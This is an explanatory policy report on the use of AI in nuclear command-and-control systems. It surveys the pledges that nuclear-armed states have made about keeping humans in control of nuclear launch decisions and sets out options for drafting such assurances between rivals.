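# Assurances between nuclear-armed states about AI in nuclear weapon systems

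## Nuclear command systems, the AI in them, and what an assurance is

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five of them as nuclear weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which diplomats call the P5. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are outside the treaty. All nine depend on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3): the people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides what to do and sends orders to its nuclear forces. Computers have done part of this work since the 1950s. As newer forms of artificial intelligence (AI) spread through the armed forces, each nuclear-armed state has reason to ask how much the others will hand over to machines. One way to answer is an assurance, a spoken or written statement in which one state tells another what it will or will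 not do, in order to reduce the other's fear. Those who draft an assurance have to know where machines act, or could act, between the first warning and a launch.

### One warning, from sensor to launch

The American system is the best documented. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes it as a "system of systems" with more than 200 parts on the ground, in the air and in space, most of which also serve conventional forces. It must ensure that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise, and these requirements are in tension. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) traces how this system would handle a hypothetical Russian first strike.

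Infrared satellites are the first to detect a strike, from the heat of the rising missiles' exhaust, and ground radars pick up the missiles later in flight. American practice is to look for confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor, so that a solar reflection or a broken radar is not mistaken for an attack. Computers have processed these signals for decades. The early missile-warning radars filtered out clutter automatically, and by the 1970s satellite software could tell a missile plume from its background by its infrared signature. Developers are now applying machine learning to the same task. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Similar tools could compare a suspected launch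 with the signatures of earlier ones, or detect that a sensor has begun to malfunction.

The next step is assessment. Command centres receive the readings, and software raises an alert once they cross a preset threshold. According to Saltini and colleagues, an American alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems, though Hays says a satellite indication alone might be enough to wake the president. The software also calculates each missile's trajectory, likely point of impact and time to arrival, and officers check the result against other sources. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) gives the example of Pathfinder, a tool at the North American Aerospace Defense Command that fuses data from more than 300 sensors, previously held in separate systems, into one picture. A learning system can combine such data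 faster than people can. Judging whether a launch is an attack, a test or an accident is harder, because the answer depends on political and military context that, as Agahi points out, the system may lack.

If the warning holds up, officers convene a series of scripted conferences over secure lines. Participants first assess the sensor data, then coordinate the response in a missile attack conference, and oversee the sending of orders in a final one. The conferences connect the president, the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces. AI would serve here as decision support, sorting information, assessing threats or proposing options for the people who decide. Command centres already have software that lays out options and their consequences. A more ambitious version would simulate in near real time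 how the adversary might react to each American move, and a large language model could write up the recommendation.

In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. A military aide carries the war plans and communications gear in a briefcase called the "football". The president confirms their identity with codes on a card, then chooses from prepared options or ones that planners have adapted to the crisis. An intercontinental missile gives perhaps 15 to 30 minutes of warning, and a regional or submarine-launched one only a few. The conferences take up part of that time. No known American system makes the decision for the president, but AI influences it indirectly, through the information the president sees and the options on the list. In some other states a committee decides, such as India's Political Council, which the prime minister chairs, or Pakistan's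 National Command Authority.

Once the president has chosen, the Pentagon's command centre turns the choice into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code. Pre-programmed software helps compose the message, which goes out by several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. AI could route messages around jamming or cyberattack faster than operators can. Hays warns that automatic rerouting might also cut a key decision-maker out of the network and in effect pass authority to someone else.

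At the end of the command chain, crews check the launch order against sealed codes, and two people must each confirm it and act. Most US weapons also have permissive action links, electronic locks that open only to an authorised code and are meant to slow the process. AI might improve authentication and detect tampering at this stage, but a system optimised for speed would reduce that deliberate delay, and nobody can disable an intercontinental missile after launch.

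### Rules, machine learning and language models

Most of the long-standing automation in that chain is rule-based, meaning that programmers write the conditions and the same input always gives the same output. SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute, dates its use in Soviet and American NC3 to the Cold War. It is predictable and transparent, but programmers must constantly update it because the rules do not adapt to situations that nobody foresaw.

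In machine learning, an algorithm runs many times over a large set of examples and adjusts numerical parameters until the model links patterns in the data to the expected outputs. The model then applies those parameters to new data. Deep learning, which uses many layers of computation, is good at analysing images and acoustic or electromagnetic signals, so warning and intelligence are natural places to introduce it. Large language models are deep-learning models that developers first train on large amounts of text and can then adapt to many tasks, such as summarising, answering questions and making recommendations. They are most likely to be used in decision support, planning and training exercises.

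A learned model can fail when real conditions differ from its training data, when an adversary has tampered with that data, or when someone alters an input in a way no person would notice. Even specialists often cannot explain a particular output. Language models can also produce false statements in fluent prose. These problems are worse in nuclear warning, because there have been few nuclear crises to provide training data.

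The more immediate problem for drafters is that "AI" has no agreed definition. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the record of a workshop of 30 officials and experts, counts rule-based programs as "classic AI" in its findings and notes that the United States uses them to combine early-warning data. A background paper in the same volume limits the term, in NC3, to systems that learn from data. A US promise to keep AI out of early warning might be possible to keep under this narrower definition, but under the wider one it would already be broken when it was made.

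### People in, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a system cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can approve or stop it. These are working definitions, as Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, find no shared understanding of such terms among states, and each government may mean something different by "human control".

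The labels fit single functions better than whole arsenals. A state can require a person to approve every launch and still let software discard, without human review, radar tracks that it classes as debris. The leader who approves a launch is then in the loop but relies on information that software has already filtered. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, adds to the problem. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop pointed to a considerable literature on people who follow a machine's instructions even when they can see reasons not to.

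Soviet engineers built Dead Hand, now more often called Perimeter, to pass on launch orders if an attack had destroyed the leadership. By most accounts, a small crew in a bunker still had to act. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, cites the system as a sign that the issue of machines' involvement in launch orders is an old one.

### Launch on warning, and how warnings fail

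How much harm a machine's mistake does depends on when a state is prepared to fire. Launch on warning is a posture in which a state may fire after its sensors indicate an attack but before any warhead lands. A state can accept the risk of waiting longer only if it has second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, which usually depends on submarines at sea, mobile launchers or hardened silos.

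Sources use the term "launch under attack" differently. Hays uses it for a launch after the first detonations. According to Su and colleagues, the US defense and state departments tend to use it for a launch before the first detonations, based on evidence from several independent sensors. Others call this "launch on warning". An assurance that mentions either posture should specify when the launch would occur.

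The United States keeps its choice between these options ambiguous to deter attack. Outside analysts attribute some form of early launch to both the United States and Russia, and US officials suspect that China is moving toward it too. A retired colonel of China's rocket force has said that China can already retaliate before an enemy's weapons land.

A warning system can report an attack that is not happening (a false positive), as a Soviet system did in 1983, or miss a real one (a false negative). Making a detector less prone to one error generally makes it more prone to the other, unless the data or the method improves. Advocates of AI in early warning hope for such an improvement. Under a launch-on-warning policy, a false positive can start a war. A state that expects a stealthy, precise first strike may worry as much about false negatives, and Su and colleagues see that fear as a motive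 to put more AI into warning systems, and to do so sooner.

### Why one state's AI worries another

Much of the danger comes from secrecy. A rival cannot look inside an NC3 system, so participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop thought that states might assume the worst, for instance that the other side has connected automated launch to its early-warning sensors. They observed that China and the United States each already assume the other is pursuing nuclear AI to their detriment. A system can also be opaque to its own users. The Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying, whom Su and colleagues cite, fears that in an emergency people would doubt the output of their own systems because they could not see how it was produced.

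The case for AI in warning systems is that quicker and more reliable confirmation gives leaders more time to confer, and Hays accepts that it could, if designers and operators get it right. But faster analysis could also lead leaders to decide faster, and a rival that expects this could rush its own decisions. The workshop's participants heard both arguments and could not settle them, since nobody has tested AI against other ways of gaining time, such as a change of doctrine. Neighbouring states have the least time. During the fighting of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming one carried a nuclear warhead. That is too short for leaders to consult advisers, and Su and colleagues read the episode as a strong incentive for Pakistan to speed up its response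 with AI.

A state's fear of losing its ability to retaliate has less to do with its rival's NC3 than with the rival's search for targets, so a promise about who gives the launch order does not reduce it. Software that sifts satellite images could find mobile launchers, and better sonar processing could find submarines. Researchers at Tsinghua University wrote in 2018 that China and Russia increasingly feared that such tracking, once mature, would threaten their retaliatory forces. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, makes a similar argument about American submarines and proposes road-mobile missiles in response. These are forecasts, and no one has shown that AI can now find a whole submarine force. But a state that believes them may build more weapons, adopt launch on warning or, in a crisis, feel tempted to strike first.

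### What is publicly known about AI in NC3

Outsiders know little about AI in the nuclear weapon systems of any of the nine nuclear-armed states. SIPRI describes information on plans and practice as severely limited, and Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that they had to piece together their account from open sources.

The United States has disclosed the most. In March 2025 Gen. Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command would use AI to speed up human decision-making and would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions. Saltini and colleagues take such statements, together with OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with the US nuclear weapons complex, as signs that cutting-edge AI is very probably being integrated. The companies' work is weak evidence of this because, by their own description, it consists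 of research and of evaluating what the models can do in the nuclear domain, and does not put a model inside a warning or command system.

Other accounts are more reserved. The Federation of American Scientists workshop in February 2025 concluded that the United States was using classic AI and probably exploring machine learning, that any use of generative AI was unclear, and that much of the system was too old to run modern AI immediately. Participants knew of no agreed US guidance for judging proposals. Hays writes that by January 2026 the government had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into NC3's critical decision points. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, June 2026) judged that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though efforts continued in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity. In the following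 months, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Taken together, these accounts indicate that rule-based automation is certainly in use, machine learning for warning is in development, and the role of language models is unknown.

The commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", and that AI had not been fully worked out even for some routine tasks in his force. China has a simpler NC3 with no Cold War hardware to refit, so it could adopt new technology sooner. It is also building a layered network of warning radars and satellites, but Su and colleagues found no direct link between that effort and AI. When a member of the House of Lords asked about AI in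 NC3 in 2025, Britain's defence ministry replied that research into the risks of AI in sensitive applications was under way. A French defence ethics committee asked in January 2025 for clear chains of responsibility wherever the armed forces use AI, but did not describe nuclear systems. India plans 50 AI-enabled surveillance satellites, but its official documents contain little about AI in nuclear forces. Pakistan has mostly explored military AI without tying it to nuclear weapons, Israel keeps its whole arsenal opaque, and North Korea has taken no clear official position. A government that receives an assurance from any of these states has almost no public baseline to compare it with.

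### What makes a statement an assurance

The word "assurance" already has other uses in nuclear policy. US officials speak of assuring allies that American nuclear forces protect them. They also speak of security assurances, which promise non-nuclear states help against nuclear threats or promise not to attack them with nuclear weapons. An assurance about nuclear AI is one that a state gives to a potential enemy about how it runs its own forces.

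A treaty is legally binding, usually after ratification, and can contain agreed definitions, inspections and terms of withdrawal. An assurance may be one sentence in a summit statement. Leaders can give it quickly and without legislative approval, and a successor can drop it just as easily, so its value depends on whether the other side believes it.

A confidence-building measure is a practical step that makes a state's conduct easier for other states to understand, such as the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 or advance notice of an exercise. It is an action that can support an assurance, which is a statement. For example, a state might promise that no software can release a launch order, then brief its rival on the procedure that prevents it. A confidence-building measure can also take the legal form of a treaty, as the 1972 Soviet–American agreement on incidents at sea did.

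An assurance about AI also differs from a promise not to attack. A no-first-use policy, such as China's or India's, limits the circumstances in which a state would use nuclear weapons, while an assurance about AI limits how the state reaches and carries out that decision. A state could keep an assurance about AI and still strike first, as long as a person made the decision. It could also, in principle, automate its retaliation without breaking a no-first-use policy. The Chinese and US presidents gave an assurance about AI in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The assurance included no procedure for checking it and no limit on either arsenal.

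## What the nuclear-armed states have already promised

Nuclear-armed states made pledges about AI and nuclear weapons both before and after the statement of November 2024. By July 2026, seven of the nine had publicly backed human control over nuclear weapons in one form or another. The Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, collects their wordings in *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* and describes a "broad but loose consensus". It adds that these states have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI tools in nuclear operations, and that the major ones are not discussing how to put the principle into practice. In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached a further understanding about military AI in general, but so far the only record of it is what officials have said.

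Most of the pledges are a single sentence. To judge one, a negotiator needs to know its exact words, who gave it to whom, and in what kind of document. A pledge in a defense strategy creates different expectations from one that two presidents agree on, even if the wording is the same.

### Britain, France and the United States

In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress set up, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also wanted Washington to hold separate talks with Russia and China about AI's effect on crisis stability.

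Britain made the earliest pledge on the Association's list. In its defence AI strategy of June 2022, the government promised to ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". The pledge applies "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", so it does not rule out using AI in Britain's nuclear forces. The government also encouraged the other nuclear weapon states to make similar commitments.

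Within weeks, Britain, France and the United States submitted a broader text, a joint working paper, to the NPT Review Conference of August 2022, where the treaty's members periodically review how it is working. They committed to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the pledge beyond the launch order to the warning and analysis that leaders receive. Another point in the paper calls for "a deliberate process allowing leaders sufficient time" to gather information and weigh their options in a crisis, but does not mention AI. In *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) infer from the two points that the three governments should restrain their own use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications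 (NC3) and keep backups for it. The working paper itself does not rule out any particular system.

In October 2022 the Biden administration adapted the sentence for its Nuclear Posture Review, which set out its nuclear policy. The administration promised to keep a human "in the loop", again for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

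The United States then tried to get more states to support the joint wording. In February 2023 it included the sentence in the preliminary version of a political declaration on responsible military AI, which it planned to open to other governments. The version launched that November omitted it. According to Su and colleagues, US consultations with allies had suggested that AI in nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion". A year later, the declaration had 58 endorsements. The sentence reappeared in the outcome document of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, which Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States endorsed.

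In section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons. This is the only pledge on the Association's list written into law. The requirement is narrower than the posture review's because it covers how people carry out the president's decision, not the information on which the president bases it.

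The Trump administration restated the policy in May 2026, in its national report to that year's NPT Review Conference. It promised that "in all cases" a human would stay "in the loop" for informing and executing any presidential decision to start or end nuclear use. The report added "in all cases" to the 2022 wording and removed "all actions critical to". The Arms Control Association treats the new sentence as a reaffirmation. Gen. Cotton's Senate testimony of March 2025, which kept the older wording, also suggests that the policy is the same, though a careful rival might ask why the text changed.

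France made its pledge in the joint paper of 2022. Its own report to the 2026 conference refers to that commitment under the heading "Control over nuclear weapons and decision of use".

### China and the statement of November 2024

In a 2021 position paper on military AI as a whole, China said that nobody should use it as "a tool to start a war or pursue hegemony" and proposed that each state create a mechanism to ensure that humans remain responsible. American officials wanted a pledge specifically about nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 one of them publicly urged China and Russia to declare that only humans, not AI, would control such weapons. The first formal US–Chinese talks on AI took place in Geneva the same month, but a Reuters report carried by BusinessLIVE (2024) cast doubt on whether they had covered nuclear decision-making. In September China attended the summit in South Korea but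 did not endorse its text.

Two months later, China accepted a shorter sentence. Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The White House said they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese government's summary of the meeting made the same point about nuclear weapons. Because each side published the commitment itself, it would be hard for either to claim later that the other misreported the conversation.

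The two presidents' sentence covers only the decision itself, which is narrower than American policy at the time. The posture review applied to the actions that inform and execute a decision. The narrower scope may have made it easier for China to agree.

BusinessLIVE called the statement the first of its kind for the two countries, but said it was unclear whether further talks would follow. Official talks on nuclear arms had briefly resumed, then stalled. Biden left office in January 2025, and that March Su and colleagues considered it an open question whether and how the new administration would develop the commitment. In July 2026, the Association still knew of no talks on the matter.

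In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, disarmament and nonproliferation, China called it "essential to ensure that human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and called for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control to prevent unauthorized actions. The quoted sentence does not name nuclear weapons, and it reads more as advice to every state than as an undertaking by China. The 2024 statement is therefore the only explicit Chinese pledge about nuclear use on the Association's list.

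### Russia

Russia has mostly taken its own position on rules for military AI. In its comments on General Assembly resolution 79/239, a December 2024 text about AI in the military domain, it called human control over AI-equipped weapons "an important constraint" and placed responsibility for the use of force on the human decision-maker. It also objected to several terms in other states' proposals, including "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement", arguing that international law does not clearly define them and that they therefore do not belong in international agreements.

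In its national report to the 2026 NPT Review Conference, Russia wrote that it continuously makes sure that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders. The English is an unofficial machine translation, so a drafter should check the Russian before relying on a word such as "decisive". Much like the rocket force commander's remark of December 2024, the sentence describes what Russia does now and makes no promise about the future. It also uses "involvement" and "judgment", which are close to words that Moscow will not accept in an agreement when others propose them. Anyone who wants Russia to sign an agreement might therefore do better to start from Russia's own sentence than from the Western one.

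### India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

India has made the plainest pledge. Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". He was addressing the members as a whole, who include India's nuclear-armed neighbors, Pakistan and China.

Pakistan's promise is less direct. In its comments on resolution 79/239, it noted that some states had committed to "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and called this "a principle Pakistan supports and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse". This supports the principle but does not quite commit Pakistan to following it. In NPT usage, "nuclear-weapon states" means the P5, so read strictly, Pakistan was urging five other countries to endorse the principle. Pakistan committed itself more clearly by endorsing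 the South Korean summit text, which contains the full Western formula. India did not endorse that text.

Russia rejected Pakistan's preferred phrase, "meaningful human control", in its comments on the same resolution, so any text for all the nuclear-armed states would need different words.

Israel and North Korea appear to have made no pledge. Neither has an entry on the Association's list, and neither endorsed the summit text. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise to keep people in control of them. North Korea's September 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. The law does not mention AI, and "automatic" may refer to standing orders for officers rather than to a machine.

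### The Trump–Xi understanding of November 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen during the APEC summit on November 19. The first two meetings produced agreements that included better communication on AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. One result was a channel for AI-related incidents, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported in September.

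US treasury secretary Scott Bessent announced the Shenzhen understanding in a CNBC television interview on November 20. The Straits Times reported his remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

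The first of these phrasings applies to any military decision, while the other two apply only to major ones. All three are about military AI in general. A nuclear launch is surely a major military action, so the understanding ought to include it, but Bessent's reported remarks do not mention nuclear weapons. They are also weaker than the 2024 statement on one point, since a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it.

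Trump was vaguer when he spoke to reporters the same day. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes him as saying that "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". Bessent had described an agreement already made, but Trump spoke of the guardrails as a future step and did not explain what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. At the APEC summit that week, he had also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and it is unclear whether that position leaves room for a binding text.

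China's account contains no military language. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), relying on the official news agency, reported Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xi urged this on both sides, but the account does not present it as agreed. Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026) had already reported the phrase in September from Xi's talks with Trump in Washington, where it also concerned AI in general.

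Rediff (2026) compared the American and Chinese versions, and its English translation of Xi's words used "security risks" instead of "safety risks" and did not include "always". Chinese uses one word for both safety and security, so anyone who wants to build on the sentence should work from the Chinese original.

The two accounts are compatible, since Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described and then preferred to publish something more general. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* confirms that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. If Beijing later took a narrower view of the conversation, Washington would have no Chinese text to cite. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the sentence about nuclear weapons within a day or so.

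The arrangement has no text, and much else about it is unsettled. According to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved*, neither government has explained how it would operate or how anyone would monitor compliance, and they have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

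These public accounts neither repeat nor withdraw the 2024 statement. That statement is still more useful for nuclear weapons than the newer understanding, because it mentions them explicitly and both sides put it in writing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, which gives them an early chance to put the newer understanding in writing too.

### The meetings with Vladimir Putin

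Trump also met the Russian president in Shenzhen on November 19, first alone and then with Xi. The Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov told reporters about the first meeting, which lasted about 40 minutes. According to *Кремъл разкри подробности от срещата Тръмп-Путин* in the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт, he said the two presidents discussed the war in Ukraine, relations between their countries and preparation for the three-way session. The topics reported there did not include AI or nuclear weapons. Ushakov said the presidents made no major announcements because they were saving those for the meeting with Xi.

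Nuclear weapons were a main subject of the three-way meeting. The last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic arsenals had expired in February 2026. In opening remarks reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), Trump said the three countries were in a unique position to discuss cutting the number of nuclear weapons and the risk of their use, and Xi called for "every effort" to prevent nuclear war. The three leaders issued a four-point joint text, published as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In the last point, they reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and announce a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration does not mention AI.

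Putin did say, however, that the leaders discussed AI. He told a press conference after the three-way meeting that AI creates both opportunities and threats and that "we talked about this too," according to the Russian parliament's newspaper (Парламентская газета, *Путин рассказал, что обсуждалось на трехсторонней встрече в Шэньчжэне*, 2026). He did not connect AI with nuclear weapons in the reported remark. Fakti.bg's *Putin Calls Meeting with Trump and Xi Productive and Makes Important Admission* reports that, according to Putin, nobody would force the three countries to implement the decisions, and they had not agreed to meet regularly in this format.

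AI and nuclear weapons were both on the agenda, but no public account shows the leaders discussing AI in nuclear forces. The promised dialogue on nuclear risks could cover the subject, though the declaration doesn't require it to.

### Which of these pledges are assurances

The table separates the pledges that governments made to other states from those that only set national policy. None of them is a treaty.

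| Speaker and date | Addressee | Spoken or written | What it covers | How far it binds | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | The public | Written, in a defence strategy | Political control of British nuclear weapons | Government policy, open to change | National policy |
| Britain, France and the United States, August 2022 | All NPT members, including China and Russia | Written, in a working paper | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Political commitment | Assurance to a wide audience |
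| United States, October 2022 | The public | Written, in the posture review | The same actions, for the president's decisions | Policy of one administration | National policy |
| China and the United States, November 2024 | Each other | Spoken, then written in both governments' summaries | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political commitment with no means of checking | Assurance to a rival |
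| US Congress, fiscal 2025 | The US government | Written, in a statute | Human action in executing the president's decisions | US law, with no obligation to other states | National policy |
| Pakistan, comments on the December 2024 resolution | UN members | Written | Decisions on nuclear use | Support for a principle | National policy |
| China, November 2025 | The public | Written, in a white paper | "Relevant weapons systems", nuclear ones not named | General statement of policy | National policy |
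| India, February 2026 | Conference on Disarmament | Spoken | Decisions on nuclear weapons | Political commitment | Assurance to a wide audience |
| United States, May 2026 | NPT members | Written, in a national report | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Policy of one administration | National policy, reported to rivals |
| Russia, 2026 | NPT members | Written, in a national report | The human role "in the field of nuclear weapons" | Description of current practice | National policy, reported to rivals |
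| China and the United States, November 2026 | Each other | Spoken only | Military AI in general, nuclear weapons not named | Unclear, as the two accounts differ | Assurance to a rival, on the American account |

Statements made in international forums are borderline cases. When three Western powers tell a conference that includes Russia and China how they will run their nuclear forces, they offer those rivals some reassurance, and India's statement in Geneva does the same for its rivals. But these governments asked for nothing in return, and no rival had to reply. If one of them later changed its mind, it would disappoint a large audience but would not be breaking a promise to any particular state.

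Only China and the United States have addressed each other directly. The Arms Control Association lists no comparable statement between the United States and Russia, which have the two largest arsenals, or between India and Pakistan, which have the least time to judge a warning. It also lists none between India and China, or between Russia and either Britain or France.

National policy can still bind a government more firmly than an assurance does. Section 1638 remains US policy until Congress changes it, whereas a new president can let a predecessor's summit statement lapse by not repeating it. The section uses "should" rather than the stronger "shall", and no foreign government can demand that the United States comply. But an American negotiator could cite it to China or Russia as evidence that at least part of a US promise would outlast the president who made it.

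## Deciding what the promise covers

Most pledges so far cover either only the decision to use nuclear weapons, or also the actions that inform that decision and carry it out. There are at least three other options. A state can rule out particular uses of AI, such as automatic retaliation. It can keep AI out of certain warning or advice functions, or it can promise not to use AI against the other side's command system and retaliatory forces. These options range roughly from narrow promises that require a state to give up little to broad ones that require it to give up more, but the broader ones do not include the narrower ones. For example, a state that kept its promise to leave its rival's command system alone could still let a machine launch the state's own missiles. A serious text will therefore probably combine several options.

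### A person takes the launch decision

The narrowest promise is that only a human being will decide to use a state's nuclear weapons. It forbids software from deciding on a launch by itself, but still allows AI to detect an attack, assess it, rank the options and route the order. India used this scope at the United Nations in October 2026, when its delegate, Manish Tewari, said that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). Tewari also acknowledged that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions", which this promise does not answer.

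Most states would give up very little by making the promise, since no nuclear-armed state has said it wants a machine to make this decision. The promise could matter to a state that wants retaliation to be automatic in case a first strike kills its leaders. Even that state might sign, because the sentence has a loophole. A leader could approve a rule in peacetime under which missiles fire if sensors detect nuclear explosions and contact with the capital is lost. The state could then claim that a human made the decision when the leader approved the rule. Adding "on each occasion, after the events that prompt it" would close the loophole.

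States may also understand "the decision" differently. Su and colleagues point out that in India one council authorises nuclear use and another supplies the information for it. Russia's doctrine involves several judgments before any launch, such as how serious a threat a conventional attack poses. A negotiator should ask which of these steps the other side counts as part of the decision.

### People control what informs and executes the decision

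A wider promise could read: "People will control every action critical to informing or executing a decision to use nuclear weapons." Britain, France and the United States have already accepted nearly identical wording. This promise would forbid a warning that goes from sensor to leader without anyone checking it, and a launch order that software writes and sends by itself. It would still allow AI at every step, as long as a person controls that step.

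What the promise covers depends largely on which actions count as "critical", and Su and colleagues find that no government has fully explained this. Two governments could start with US doctrine, which divides nuclear command and control into five functions: managing forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing forces (Lt. Gen. Shanahan, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, 2025). Planning and monitoring inform a decision, and directing forces executes it. The governments could go through the tasks under each function and discuss hard cases, such as whether software that discards radar clutter is performing a critical action.

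The promise requires the state to keep trained people at every critical step, even where software could be faster. It also gives the state's rival grounds to question any automated tool that becomes public.

The UN General Assembly set out a competing version in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence into command, control* (2025). It demanded "human control and oversight" over NC3 systems and urged nuclear weapon states to declare that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. According to the United Nations, 118 states voted for the resolution and nine voted against it, including Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that all the nuclear-armed states either opposed it or abstained, which means China, India and Pakistan abstained.

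In France's *Explanation of vote After the vote* (2025), a joint statement, the three Western governments complained that the resolution included too little about AI's potential benefits. They did not object to human control as such, and they repeated their own sentence about "informing and executing". A drafter who wants their support should probably start from that sentence and might add a line on AI's benefits.

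### Certain uses are off the table

A state can also rule out particular systems, for example: "No system of ours will launch a nuclear weapon, or order a launch, unless a person gives the order at the time." This forbids automatic retaliation, whether the trigger is a sensor reading or lost contact with the capital. The ban covers both software that learns from data and software that follows rules written in the 1970s, so the parties do not have to agree on what AI is.

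The list can be longer. In December 2024 experts met in Geneva under the Normandy P5 Initiative, a dialogue on nuclear risks that the Strategic Foresight Group and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) launched separately from the official P5 process. The organisers' summary, GCSP's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025), records the view that automated launch is extremely risky and "must not be used". It also contains a proposal for joint P5 guidelines against systems that might automatically start a pre-emptive strike because an algorithm has predicted an attack.

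Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. In October 2025 they believed none was yet operating, though Russia was reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. They say the ban might have to cover every platform that can carry either conventional or nuclear arms, because a state could otherwise evade it by calling its drone conventional.

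All of this still permits AI for warning and advice, including a language model that recommends a launch. It also permits a system like Russia's Perimeter, as long as a crew still has to act. The main burden falls on states that worry about losing their leadership, which would give up a form of insurance. Russia might have to redesign or abandon Poseidon. Covering dual-use platforms would be much more burdensome, because it would restrict uncrewed aircraft and submarines that armed forces want for ordinary warfare. The text also has to exempt guidance in flight, since a ballistic missile already steers itself after launch.

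### AI stays out of some warning and advice functions

A state willing to restrict its own warning system could write, "We will not use machine learning to declare that an attack is under way, or language models to write the assessments our leaders rely on to decide whether to use nuclear weapons." Rule-based software could still combine sensor data, and AI could help with maintenance, communications, cyber defence and warhead safety.

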